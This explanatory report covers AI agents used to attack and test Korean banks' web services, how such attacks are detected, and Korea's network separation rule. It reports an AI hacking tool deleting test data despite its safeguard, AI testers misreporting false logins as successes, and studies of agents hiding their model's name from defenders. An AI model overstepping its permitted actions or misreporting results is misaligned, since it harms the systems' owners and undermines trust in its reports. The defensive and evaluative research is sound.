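The bank first decides what Xint Web may test. It gives the tool a web address and, for pages behind a login, a test account. It can also exclude sensitive pages, such as those for payments or administrators. Xint's *Continuous Pentesting, Powered by AI* describes the next steps, and the loan website can serve as an example.

1. Map the service. AI agents move through the site as a user would. They record each endpoint (an address at which the site accepts requests) and how the endpoints connect. On the loan website, they would learn that a list of customers leads to individual applications.
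2. Form a hypothesis. The agents generate 30 to 50 attack scenarios for each address. One might be that the application page also opens for customers who belong to another loan agent.
3. Test it. The agents send the requests that the scenario calls for, often using the reply to one request to write the next.
4. Confirm it. A separate verifier checks the result against the live site, in case the first agent misread a reply.
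5. Report it. The bank receives a description of the flaw, a severity rating, a working demonstration and a suggested repair.
6. Retest. Once developers have made the repair, the bank runs the test again to see whether the attack still works.

Testing a live banking service can also disrupt it. Xint's *How to Safely Implement Autonomous AI Agents for Pentesting Live Apps* (2026) lists the limits that the company's "safe mode" imposes. The software sends about two requests a second, slows down if the site returns many errors, and blocks any command that would change or delete data. It may read another user's record but not alter it, and an employee can stop the scan with one button. Xint says it has scanned more than 2,500 web domains in this mode without disrupting any.

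These limits also restrict what a test can cover. At two requests a second, a 12-hour test can send 86,400 requests. If each scenario took ten requests, that would cover roughly 170 to 290 addresses, which might be one application but not everything a large bank runs.

Some flaws are also hard to confirm without changing data. Xint gives the example of a transfer form that accepts a negative amount and so adds money to the sender's balance. Safe mode should block the transfer needed to prove this flaw, so a bank would need to test it on a copy of the system, while criminals can try it on the live one.

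### Why a scanner misses the loan website's flaw

A conventional scanner works well for flaws that produce the same signs on every website, such as a database error or an outdated version number, but the loan website's flaw produces no such sign.

Suppose the bank sets up two test accounts on the loan website, for agents A and B, and gives each an invented customer. The tester logs in as A, opens A's customer's record, then requests the record of B's customer, and gets a normal page both times. The two pages have the same layout and the same "success" status code, so a scanner that looks for errors finds none.

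The second page is a flaw only because a business rule says agents may see only their own customers. An AI agent can infer that rule from clues such as a menu item called "My customers" and check whether the site enforces it. The invented customers make the result easy to confirm without exposing a real person's data.

Security specialists call this an insecure direct object reference, one of a wider class of business-logic flaws that let people do things the business never intended. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with American and Australian partners, says these flaws are common and hard to prevent once software is in use. In 2019 one of them exposed more than 800 million financial files at a US company, including bank statements and mortgage documents.

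CISA says that some scanners can detect the flaw if someone configures them for the particular site and, in some cases, writes custom rules. But that person must already know the business rule. Scanners may also never reach the relevant page because, according to *YURASCANNER* (Stafeev, Recktenwald and colleagues, 2025), they have limited ability to work out the sequences of steps that lead deep into a modern web application.

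Leano (2026), in *Using Context to Discover IDOR Vuln in Healthcare Co*, describes a similar case from Xint's own work. The agents had one doctor's login at a hospital. They noticed that the site identified doctors by number and found that the account could open the records of every patient in the hospital, including recordings of appointments. The site blocked access to other hospitals' patients, so its developers had considered access but mistakenly limited it by hospital instead of by doctor.

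The hospital case also shows how an AI agent could go wrong. Doctors sometimes need to see a colleague's patients, for instance in an emergency, and a bank may also want a branch manager to see every agent's applications. An AI agent will report a normal feature as a flaw if it infers too strict a rule, or miss a real leak if the rule is too loose. Someone at the bank who knows the actual rule has to settle doubtful cases.

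### Testing with and without the source code

Xint Web is a black-box tool, so it can access only what the running site exposes. Theori also sells Xint Code, a white-box tool that reads a program's source code and traces how data moves through it.

On the loan website, a white-box tool could find code that fetches an application without first checking who requested it. It could also find a forgotten page that no menu links to. A black-box tool might never find that page, but it tests the running service, including server settings that do not appear in the code. Xint recommends using the white-box tool on the code first, then the black-box tool on the live site. Theori's announcement about Woori covered only the black-box tool.

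The two methods also produce different kinds of evidence. A black-box test shows whether the tester actually opened the other agent's customer record. A white-box tool may report a missing check even though another part of the system already blocks the request. This difference matters for Theori's results because the best-documented ones come from source code.

### Theori in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

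The largest independent test of Theori's methods was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. They had to find and repair flaws the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for AI models, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026).

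Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. They also found 18 real flaws. Each successful task cost about $152 on average. DARPA reported that the systems found 86% of the planted flaws in the final, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier.

Theori's system, RoboDuck, came third with 210.7 points, behind Team Atlanta with 392.8 and Trail of Bits with 219.4. RoboDuck scored highest for demonstrating flaws in Java code, which many banks use. It also lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions, more than any other team, and would have come second if no team had lost points this way.

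The scores partly reflect how reliably the systems ran. RoboDuck showed no activity after the fourth of seven phases, and Trail of Bits' system stopped earlier. Zhang and colleagues found that a conventional fuzzer, which feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes, could find 34 of the 63 flaws by itself. The AI systems contributed mainly by finding another 22 that the fuzzer could not, many of which required understanding what the code did.

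This is good evidence that Theori can build an AI agent that finds flaws, but weaker evidence about Xint Web. The competitors had the source code, and most could prove a flaw by making a program crash or misbehave in some other way that software could detect. The loan website does not crash when it shows the wrong customer, so the tester has to recognise the error.

### AI agents against ten professionals

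A study at a US university came closer to what happens in a bank. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professional testers and several AI agents attack the same live network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers compared up to ten hours of work from each and scored the findings by severity and technical difficulty.

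Their own agent, ARTEMIS (not to be confused with ARTEX), came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The table compares two versions of ARTEMIS with the professionals. It counts a flaw more than once if several people reported it, and the professionals' hourly cost is a typical US rate.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with several AI models | 11 | 9 (82%) | $59 |
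| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 (55%) | $18 |
| Ten professionals, combined | 71 | 69 (97%) | About $60 |

The better version of ARTEMIS cost about as much per hour as a person, and nearly half of the cheaper version's findings were wrong.

An AI agent can misread a website. In one false alarm, ARTEMIS tried some default passwords, received replies with the "success" code and reported that it had logged in. The site had actually sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed immediately.

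ARTEMIS also missed an important flaw for a similar reason. Eight of the ten professionals found a web page that gave them control of Windows machines, but using it required a mouse and screen. ARTEMIS worked through text commands and struggled with the page, so it reported some minor configuration errors and moved on. Working through text commands helped it elsewhere. The professionals gave up on an outdated server when their browsers would not load it, while ARTEMIS connected from the command line and found a way in.

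Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed. It found each one with at least one level of hint, which suggests that its main weakness was noticing where to look. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment with a similar result. GPT-4 succeeded against 87% of a set of known flaws when it had a description of each, and 7% when it did not.

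The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is short for a penetration test, which usually takes one or two weeks, and ten people are too few for firm conclusions about the profession. The ranking also favoured technically difficult attacks, while a bank may care more about an easy flaw that exposes thousands of customers.

### What the 2026 studies add

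The models in the university study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, and AISI's tests show how much models' hacking ability has improved since. Agents probably miss a smaller proportion of flaws now, but research published in 2026 suggests that they still have some of the same difficulties.

*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) tested agents on 30 web hacking challenges with no published solutions, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. The best agents solved 19, or 63%, which the researchers judged to be below human level. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, did as well as the best agent they had built specially for the task, though it needed more steps and cost more.

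*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) tested five open-source AI tools on 70 vulnerable web targets. According to the paper, such agents do much worse when a site has an unstable connection, unusual error messages or a firewall that blocks suspicious requests. Banks' websites often have such a firewall. The study separates exploring a site from exploiting a flaw, because an agent that gets lost while exploring never gets to try the exploit. Getting lost is a concern for a tool like Xint Web, which has to explore a site from an address alone.

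*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, found that 32% of the studies it covered reported cost, while only 11% reported how often agents hallucinated, or made things up. According to the survey, an invented finding can become a false alarm or lead someone to apply an unsafe fix.

Business-logic flaws, which AI testing is supposed to be especially good at finding, only recently got their own benchmark. *Discovery or Memorization?* (October 2026) tests whether AI can discover real ones. When Woori adopted Xint, it therefore had little independent evidence about the ability that most distinguishes Xint from a scanner.

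### False alarms and missed flaws in Xint's figures

Xint advertises a false-alarm rate below 25%, compared with 75% or more for traditional tools. *Xint's False Positive Rate* (Leano, 2026) explains how the company arrived at its figure. Researchers took the findings that Xint rated most serious and tried to make each attack work, usually for 15 to 20 minutes. If they failed, they counted the finding as false.

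Leano reports that 3 of 17 findings in OpenSSL were false alarms, as were 4 of 21 in Ghostscript and 6 of 27 in Postgres. The overall rate is 20% (13 of 65), which fits the advertised claim. But the results for at least OpenSSL and Postgres came from scans of source code, not tests of live websites. The OpenSSL scan flagged 411 possible flaws, and the 18% false alarm rate covers only the 17 that Xint rated critical. Leano acknowledges that the rate may differ for less serious findings.

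Xint Web might do better than 20% because its verifier tries every attack on the live site before reporting it, but it might do worse on business-logic flaws, where an attack can work as intended and still break no rule. 방 reported Theori's claim that the tool produces far fewer false alarms than scanners, but gave no figure.

Checking for false alarms takes staff time, which can add to the cost of using a tool. Ten hours of the cheaper ARTEMIS version cost about $180, or $30 for each of its six valid findings. If a professional at $60 an hour spent 20 minutes checking each of its 11 findings, the checking would add $220 and bring the cost to about $67 per valid finding. The same calculation raises the more expensive version's cost per valid finding from about $66 to $90. The cheaper version still costs less per valid finding, but the gap narrows from about $36 to $23, and it found fewer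 flaws.

A tool can avoid false alarms by reporting only what it can prove, but it will then leave out real flaws that are hard to prove. Leano therefore argues that a false-alarm rate of zero would be a bad sign. Missed flaws may be the more serious problem for a bank, because they stay open with nobody looking for them, whereas a false alarm wastes an hour.

Xint's results also vary between scans. Leano (2026), in *FAQ*, says that about 60% to 70% or more of the "core vulnerability scenarios" recur in every scan, and recommends combining the results of several scans. If a scan had a 65% chance of finding a particular flaw, two scans would find it 88% of the time and three 96%. This assumes that the scans are independent, but an agent that misunderstands who may see which customers' data could make the same mistake in every scan.

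Conventional scanners' results also vary between scans. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for ZAP, a widely used free scanner, says that repeated scans of an unchanged site can give slightly different results, usually because ZAP explores the site differently. One clean report from an AI tool or a conventional scanner does not show that a site is safe.

### Finding flaws faster than the bank repairs them

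Even if Woori's assessments are 28 times faster, its flaws do not disappear 28 times faster, because repairs take as long as before.

Suppose a bank's tests find 20 flaws a month and its developers can repair 20 a month. Writing, checking and installing each repair takes 30 days from the report. Shortening the test from two weeks to 12 hours then cuts the time a flaw stays open after testing begins from 44 days to 30.5, or by 31%.

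Now suppose the faster tool finds 30 flaws a month while the developers still repair 20. The queue grows by ten a month, and if developers repair flaws in the order they were found, each new one has to wait for those ahead of it.

| Test | Extra flaws in the queue | Days to find | Days to repair, including the wait | Total days open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0 | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| 12 hours | 0 | 0.5 | 30 | 30.5 |
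| 12 hours, after about four weeks | 9 | 0.5 | 43.5 | 44 |
| 12 hours, after six months | 60 | 0.5 | 120 | 120.5 |

In this example, nine extra flaws in the queue cancel the whole gain, and that many build up in less than a month.

A bank gains more if it also tests more often. If it previously tested twice a year, a new flaw waited about 91 days on average for the next test and stayed open for about 135 days in total. Nightly tests would cut that total to about 31 days. Most of this reduction comes from testing more often. The growing queue would still cancel the reduction after about seven months.

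In one respect, the example makes faster testing look worse than it is. The ten extra flaws a month were already in the bank's systems, but the old tests missed them. A bank that knows about its flaws can repair the most dangerous ones first, or take a leaking page offline until it can repair it. But these measures also need staff, and Korean banks already had a backlog.

AI may also speed up repairs. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems in the final took an average of 45 minutes to produce a patch. But many patches were wrong. Zhang and colleagues put RoboDuck's patch accuracy at 31.7%, compared with 83.8% for the winner, although most of RoboDuck's bad patches came in bursts on one or two tasks.

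Even a patch that passes a retest can be wrong. In a separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues, human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic check. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others closed one route to the flaw but left another open. On the loan website, a developer might add the missing check to the application page but not to the link that downloads the same application as a document. The page would pass a retest, but the customer's data would still be exposed through the link.

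Xint itself advises customers to keep security engineers involved in repairs. In August 2026 the company wrote on its blog that language models "uncover more bugs than teams can patch". In November it reported that using its platform had helped a security team at the carmaker Kia fix 50% more flaws with the same number of people. This is a supplier's account of one customer, but in the example, a 50% increase would raise repairs to 30 a month, equal to the number of flaws found, and the queue would stop growing.

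## Can a bank detect an AI-driven attack as it happens?

A bank can often detect an AI-driven attack as it happens, because the AI hacking tools of 2026 send many requests, repeat themselves and leave distinctive traces. Detection is less reliable when the attacker slows the tool down, spreads its requests over many internet addresses or edits its code. Detection also does little good if the data is stolen before anyone responds, so Theori and the FBI have urged firms to automate part of the response.

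### From a log entry to a blocked account

Monitoring starts with logs. Each time someone opens a page on the loan website, the server records the time, the visitor's internet (IP) address, the account, the page and whether the request succeeded. Firewalls and employees' computers keep logs too, and a bank usually collects all these logs in one place.

Software then compares the logs with detection rules. A signature rule matches something specific to a known tool or attack, such as the name a hacking program sends when it connects. A behavioural rule matches unusual activity, such as one account opening 100 applications in an hour. When a rule matches, the software raises an alert, and an analyst checks whether the activity has an innocent explanation. If not, the analyst can end the session, lock the account, block the address or take the page offline.

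The loan website's flaw is hard to catch this way, because the log records an intruder's request for another agent's customer as an ordinary success. A rule could raise an alert whenever a loan agent opens another agent's application, but a bank that knew to write that rule could have closed the flaw by adding the same check to the website. The bank can still notice how many applications are opened, because the intruder goes on to open thousands and no loan agent does that.

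### What an AI agent changes

If an intruder takes one record a second and an analyst needs 30 minutes to pick up the alert, investigate it and lock the account, the intruder will have taken 1,800 records by then. Blocking the account after one minute would limit the loss to 60 records.

An agent can also work on many targets at once. If it probes 20 of a bank's websites, the same few analysts receive 20 sets of alerts. When the targets are spread across 20 banks, each bank sees only its own share of the activity, and the pattern may become clear only when the banks compare logs.

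Everspin, a Korean company that sells web security software, timed ARTEX on an unprotected sample website. The tool completed a preset data-collection task in 22 seconds, according to 주 (2026) in *에버스핀, ‘에버세이프 웹’으로 금융 고객사서 실제 ARTEX 공격 탐지*. Everspin cautioned that this was the time for one task on a demonstration site, and that breaking into a real financial firm is different.

The steps in an AI-driven attack are mostly familiar. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six hacking groups that used the tool to speed up work they were already doing, such as exploring networks, attacking logins and exploiting web applications. A bank's existing rules against those steps therefore still apply, but its analysts have less time to respond.

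### Theori's experiments with ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI

On 15 October, about two weeks after the first breaches became public, Theori published a white paper on ARTEX. 방 reported that the company ran ARTEX and a similar tool, CyberStrikeAI, in a controlled setting and measured the traces they left in network traffic and server logs. Theori makes Xint, which competes with such tools, and it gains customers when banks worry about AI attacks.

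The tools left information that identified them, which a signature rule can match, and patterns in the order, frequency and repetition of their requests, which a behavioural rule can match. They tended to send requests in a burst after the model finished reasoning, while a simple script usually sends them at a steadier rate. This difference might help to distinguish an agent from older kinds of automation.

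CyberStrikeAI ran a scanner that sent about 32,000 requests in 20 minutes, or roughly 27 a second. That is 13 times the rate of Xint's safe mode, and Theori warned that it could affect the availability of the service under attack. A bank can notice that much traffic without AI-specific rules. But the traffic came from the scanner, and an agent can test the loan website for its flaw with a handful of requests.

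Huntress, another security company, also found the tool easy to spot. Its *ARTEX Intrusions* describes break-ins in which attackers using ARTEX ran more than 270 commands in an hour, about one every 13 seconds, and left internal identifiers that defenders can recognise. Huntress sells monitoring, so it too has a commercial interest, but its cases come from real intrusions, unlike Theori's laboratory cases.

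### What the free detection rules do

Along with the white paper, Theori published detection rules that anyone can use for free. They come in several formats, which cover different places where an attack can leave evidence.

| Format | What it checks | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Suricata | Network traffic | A tool's characteristic requests crossing the bank's network |
| Sigma | Logs | A suspicious sequence of events on a server |
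| YARA | Files and memory | A copy of the tool on a machine the intruder has taken over |
| ModSecurity | Requests to a website | An attack request, which it can block before the site answers |

A bank can load the rules into monitoring software it may already have. It can also connect them to a playbook, a prepared list of response steps that software can carry out automatically. Investigators can run some of the rules on old logs to check whether an intruder used one of the tools weeks earlier.

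방 did not report how many attacks the rules catch or how often they flag innocent visitors. Theori derived the rules from tools it ran itself, so they should work best against unmodified copies of those tools. An attacker who can edit the code can remove an identifying name in minutes. At least 50 clones and variants of ARTEX existed by 21 October, according to 최 (2026), in *[단독] 원본 막아도 복제·변종 50개 확산…中 AI 해킹도구 '아르텍스' 한국어판까지 등장*.

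ARTEX kept spreading after the original was removed from GitHub, the code-sharing site. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some may belong to legitimate testers, but many people were running the tool, and a bank would have to keep updating any detection rules based on the traces it currently leaves.

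Rules based on behaviour should stay useful for longer, because an attacker who wants thousands of records must either make thousands of requests or find a page that returns many records at once. The attacker can still change the timing of the requests.

### The test data that ARTEX deleted

Theori also tested whether ARTEX was safe to use. During a simple vulnerability check, the tool deleted test data even though its language-model-based safeguard was switched on.

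On the loan website, for example, an agent testing whether it can alter another agent's application might try the button that withdraws it. If that works, the agent has confirmed a serious flaw but has also cancelled a real customer's loan application.

A bank that runs such a tool on live systems therefore needs limits that do not depend on a model's judgement. It can give the tool an account that cannot change or delete records, cap the number of requests at the firewall, and keep a recent backup. Theori listed points to check before adopting an AI security tool, and warned that unvetted open-source tools could also leak data or bring systems down.

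Theori, whose product Xint is such a tool, advised banks to test their own systems more often with properly controlled AI tools. Xint's safe mode is supposed to prevent deletions like ARTEX's, but 방 did not report that Theori had run the same experiment on Xint. A bank could check whether it does by running both tools on a copy of one of its systems and seeing what was missing afterwards.

The experiment suggests that a thief who uses ARTEX only to copy a bank's customer data might destroy some of it by accident.

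### Recognising an agent by its behaviour

Researchers have tried to recognise AI agents without relying on traces left by a single tool. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI web agents on decoy websites protected by common anti-bot defences, including CAPTCHA puzzles. Some of the agents got past every defence, but combining details of the network connection, the web request and the browser distinguished all six from human visitors. Features meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to detect.

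The method needs only one request, so a bank could in principle use it before an intruder had taken anything. But the human visits in the experiment came from the researchers' own machines, while a bank's customers use old phones, unusual browsers and company networks. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how often the method would mistake a customer for an agent.

An AI agent may be legitimate. A customer might ask an AI assistant to compare loans, and Woori's own copy of Xint would look like an attacker because it does attack the bank's systems, though with permission. Such tests also let a bank check its monitoring. If Xint probes a website all night and no alert appears, a real attacker might go unnoticed too.

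Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, tested whether software could tell harmful agents from harmless ones. They recorded the network traffic of agents doing ordinary tasks, such as answering questions, and of agents misusing their abilities, such as by attacking a practice website. They tried 13 existing methods of traffic analysis on 209 runs, of which 20 were malicious. All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate, but seven caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. The table compares two of the methods with simply labelling every run harmless.

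| Method | Accuracy | Malicious runs caught | Harmless runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting | 97.6% | 17 of 20 | 2 of 189 |
| FlowLens | 92.3% | 4 of 20 | 0 of 189 |
| Calling every run harmless | 90.4% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 189 |

Accuracy is misleading because most of the test runs were harmless, and on a bank's website the imbalance would be far greater. Suppose a site has 10,000 visits a day, ten of them attacks, and Deep Fingerprinting performs as well as it did in the test. It would catch eight or nine of the attacks and wrongly flag about 106 innocent visits, so roughly 93% of its alerts would be false. FlowLens flagged none of the 189 harmless runs, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, at which it would wrongly flag about 160 visits a day.

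These numbers only illustrate the problem, because Li and colleagues recorded traffic at the agent's end, where the agent's exchanges with its model are visible, while a bank sees only the requests that reach it. Even so, false alarms are one reason many organisations still rely more on written rules than on software that has learned to spot attacks.

Decoys can reduce false alarms, because a real customer has no reason to open a fake server. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services and let agents running on 15 different models attack them. The researchers identified the model in 90% to 92% of runs on two of the decoys, mostly because the agents gave the model's name when the service required it. Using only the agents' writing, they identified the model in 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on the other, compared with about 7% expected from guessing.

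They then told agents on six of the models to give a false name. The agents named their model correctly in only 8% of runs, down from 95%, but the classifier still identified it from their writing in 77%. This test was easier than the one with 15 models because it used a single type of task that the classifier had already seen. Even so, the result suggests that an attacker can hide a model's name more easily than its writing style.

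Identifying the model behind an attack might help investigators link break-ins at different banks, or help a bank choose which agents to test its defences against, but it does not stop the attack. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies the model behind a browsing agent from its actions and their timing, but assumes that the website already knows the visitor is automated. Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent recognised 97% of open-source decoys when its instructions described what to look for, and 19% when they did not.

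### Blocking without waiting for a person

On 5 December the FBI advised organisations to automate their incident response to match the speed of AI-driven attacks (Ferris, 2026, *FBI details ARTEX indicators and AI defense advice*). Its notice listed 102 IP addresses and several behavioural signs of such attacks. But the FBI told defenders to check the addresses against their current logs before blocking them (송, 2026, *FBI, AI 공격 막으려면 방어도 자동화하라…IP 102개·수칙 6가지 공유*). An address that an attacker rented in October may belong to someone else by December.

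Banks have strong reasons to block attacks quickly. In the earlier example, blocking the intruder after one minute saved 1,740 of the 1,800 records it would otherwise have taken. Software can also respond at night and on public holidays, when few analysts are at work.

Deciding when the software should act is difficult. Suppose the bank blocks any address that opens 100 applications in an hour. An intruder who uses one address and stays at 99 an hour needs more than ten days to take 25,000 records, about as many as Shinhan lost. With 100 addresses, the same intruder needs about two and a half hours, and no address reaches the limit. This is a realistic concern because Everspin's analysis of the autumn breaches describes repeated queries from changing addresses.

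The bank could instead count requests per account, but that fails if the intruder has found a way around the login. It could also count requests across the whole website, where 25,000 applications in an evening would stand out no matter how many addresses they came from. But the bank might then be able to block them only by closing the site to everyone.

A lower limit blocks more attackers, but also more legitimate users. Staff at a busy loan office may share one IP address and submit more than 100 applications in an hour at the end of the month. Mobile networks can put many customers behind a single address, so blocking one attacker there could cut off all of them. An attacker who knows the rule could also trigger it deliberately to make the bank disrupt its own service.

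Everspin proposes making automated theft take more time and computing power. Its software checks whether a request came from normal use of the page and keeps changing the page's protective code, so that an attacker has to analyse it again. The company said the product had detected attempts with ARTEX's characteristics at some of its financial clients. Ju's report does not give the number of attempts the product missed. Everspin's chief executive, Ha Young-bin, acknowledged that products of this kind often make a website worse for ordinary users but argued that Everspin's does not. The company also advised firms to keep basic protections such as access controls and limits on the number of queries.

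How much a bank should automate its response depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a bank wrongly blocks a customer's mobile banking, the customer may be unable to pay rent. A mistake on the loan website would do less harm, and the bank need not block anyone at first. When an account opens 100 applications in an hour, software could hide the identity numbers and incomes on every further page and alert an analyst, who would decide whether to lock the account. A busy loan agent could keep working with less information for half an hour, while an intruder would collect records that are much less useful for fraud.

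## Why did banks need permission to use AI for security?

Korean banks needed permission because the network separation rule bars them from connecting their internal systems to the internet, and most leading AI models run on their developers' servers. In June 2026 the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS) gave ten firms one-year exemptions for security work. The Financial Services Commission (FSC) delayed the next exemptions after the autumn breaches, but by December it planned to exempt firms with strong security from the rule altogether.

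### What the rule requires

The rule is in the Regulation on Supervision of Electronic Financial Transactions. Article 15(1)5 requires firms to physically separate their data-centre systems, and the terminals that staff connect directly to those systems, from the internet and other outside networks. The FSS's no-action letter for the 2026 exemptions restates this requirement. Article 15(1)3 covers ordinary work computers such as laptops, according to *금융회사 및 전자금융업자 내부 업무망 SaaS 활용시 망분리 예외 적용*, a briefing by the law firm Kim & Chang (김앤장).

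The authorities introduced the rule in 2013, after a cyberattack on 20 March paralysed computers at several banks and broadcasters. Separation works best against an attack that starts on an employee's computer. If someone opens an infected attachment on a machine with internet access, the malware has no network path to the accounts. If it reaches an internal machine some other way, perhaps on a USB stick, it cannot easily send data out or receive instructions.

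A bank cannot cut off all its systems, because customers and loan agents have to reach its services. The loan website from the earlier example is open to the internet and has to retrieve customers' applications, so the bank must provide a controlled route to that data. Network separation does not stop an intruder who changes the number in the web address, because other customers' records reach the intruder by the same route a legitimate agent uses.

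### Which AI tools the rule blocks

Suppose the bank wants an AI model to look for the missing check in the loan website's source code. An employee would have to send the code from an internal machine to the model developer's server and receive the answer back, but Article 15 forbids that connection.

The same conflict affects most cloud software, which runs on a supplier's servers and reaches customers over the internet. *금융회사 SaaS 이용 관련 망분리 규제 개선의 주요 내용과 시사점* (2026), a briefing by another Korean law firm, 법무법인 세종, notes that suppliers now deliver most commercial software and AI tools this way. Many products that monitor a company's computers for intruders also send their data to the supplier for analysis. Buying from a Korean supplier does not avoid the problem, because a server in Seoul is still outside the bank's network.

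Some AI tools need no such connection. A black-box tool like Xint Web sends requests to a public website from the internet, as any visitor can. Woori launched Xint in May, a month before the FSS granted the first exemptions, so it probably did not need one for this kind of testing. This may also explain how a regional bank that was not in the scheme ran a test with an AI agent. The rule was a much greater obstacle to using AI to read source code and monitor internal systems than to using it to test public websites.

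### How the FSC loosened the rule before the attacks

Firms had complained that separation made their work inefficient, hindered research and kept them from using new technology, according to Asia Business Daily's *Increased Use of Generative AI in Financial Sector... Authorities Announce Roadmap*. In response to these complaints, which had little to do with hackers, the FSC published a roadmap on 13 August 2024 for relaxing the rule in three stages.

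The roadmap let firms apply to use generative AI through the regulatory sandbox, where the regulator conditionally exempts a named firm from a rule for a trial. Any generative AI service could qualify, but each needed approval. Applications opened in September 2024, and the FSC approved the first services that December.

On 20 April 2026 the Financial Services Commission (FSC) created a standing exemption for office software, such as programs for writing documents and holding video meetings. The FSC's *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026) explains that firms no longer needed sandbox approval for these programs if they met certain security requirements. Firms still had to choose software that a body such as the Financial Security Institute (FSI) had assessed, and check their own compliance twice a year, according to *내부업무망 SaaS 이용 제도화 관련 FAQ*.

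That exemption was of limited use to security teams. It covered work computers under Article 15(1)3, but data-centre systems still had to be kept separate under Article 15(1)5. It also excluded software that handles customers' identity numbers, as 김앤장 notes.

Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview two weeks earlier, and the FSC's priorities soon changed. At its 22 May meeting with security chiefs, it announced that it would urgently ease the rules for AI that tests for vulnerabilities and for cloud-based security tools. The regulation itself stayed unchanged, but selected firms would receive a no-action letter, in which the FSS promises not to treat a particular activity as a violation. By 23 June, the FSS had issued letters to ten firms, including Hana's bank.

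### The conditions attached to an exemption

The letter lets a firm connect its data-centre systems directly to an approved outside service, but only for the security work described in the firm's application. The table shows how the letter's main conditions apply to a bank that wants an outside model to read the loan website's code.

| Condition | What it means for the bank |
|---|---|
| The service holds at least one of seven recognised security certificates | A new supplier without a certificate is ruled out, however good its tool |
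| The bank pays for a managed business version, and the supplier agrees not to train on its data | Staff cannot paste the code into a free chatbot |
| The bank blocks other internet access, outside interfaces and third-party apps | The terminal can reach the model but not the rest of the internet |
| Staff log in with more than one form of identification and have only the access they need | A thief needs more than a stolen password |
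| The bank monitors and controls the entry and transfer of personal credit information and identity numbers | Staff have to check the files for real customers' details |
| The bank encrypts the connection and keeps usage logs for at least a year | Investigators can later find out who sent what |

The limits on personal data make it easier to use AI on source code than on logs. Source code should not contain real customers' details, so a bank can send it to a model without exposing them. But to detect that one loan agent has opened 100 applications in an hour, a monitoring service needs logs that show which account opened which records. The bank can replace names and identity numbers with codes, but it has to do so correctly for every system.

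The certificates cover how a supplier protects its own service, not whether a model's findings are right or its suggested repairs are safe. 방 reported that Kim Sung-woong, head of the FSI's AI security research institute, told financial firms' security and privacy chiefs on 8 September that they also had to verify outside data, models and code. A developer who knows the loan website should therefore read a suggested repair before installing it.

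Exempted firms must also report what they learn about AI's risks and about effective defences, and the government uses the reports to write guidelines for the whole sector. The FSS can still take action if a firm breaks the conditions or gave false information, or if circumstances change substantially. A bank that relies on an exempted service for monitoring therefore needs a backup in case it loses the exemption.

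### Who applied and who was chosen

The Financial Services Commission restricted the June round to large firms. In September it lowered the thresholds for a second round and admitted electronic payment companies under separate criteria, according to its *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026).

| | June round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum assets | 10 trillion won | 2 trillion won |
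| Minimum regular staff | 1,000 | 300 |
| Eligible firms | 49 | 75, including 16 payment companies |
| Places | About 10 | Up to 15 |
| Firms chosen | 10 | 13 |

Only 20 of the 49 eligible firms applied in the June round, according to Park Min-kyu, a ruling-party lawmaker, as reported by 도 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 이억원 금융위원장 "AI 공격은 AI로 막아야"⋯망분리 완화 추진*. Park blamed the one-year limit, because a firm might spend heavily on a system and then have to switch it off. That is plausible, but some firms may have lacked the staff to run such a system or preferred to let others try it first.

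More than half of the firms that could have applied for an exemption did not, which weakens the claim that the rule was the main reason banks used so little AI in security. But the FSC turned down half of those that did apply, so the rule still kept at least ten firms from using tools they wanted.

The selection also favours firms that need the least help, because assessors look at a firm's existing security and its experience with AI. An FSS official acknowledged that this could give large companies an advantage (임, 2026, *금융권 망분리 테스트 신청 문턱 낮췄지만 또 '대형사 우위'*). The policy is reasonable, since a firm that cannot manage its existing systems may not be able to supervise a new outside connection, but it leaves smaller firms with older tools. Park Min-kyu said that savings banks had about six security employees on average, too few to build an advanced system on their own.

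### From postponement to a plan for lifting the rule

The FSC was due to announce the second group on 7 October. On 4 October, as the breaches mounted, its chairman, Lee Eog-weon, called for banks to quickly build defences that would "fight AI with AI". A senior official said this meant easing the rules faster. Two days later, the FSC postponed the announcement, according to *AI는 AI로 맞선다더니… 무더기 해킹사고에 망분리 속도조절* (박 and 조, 2026).

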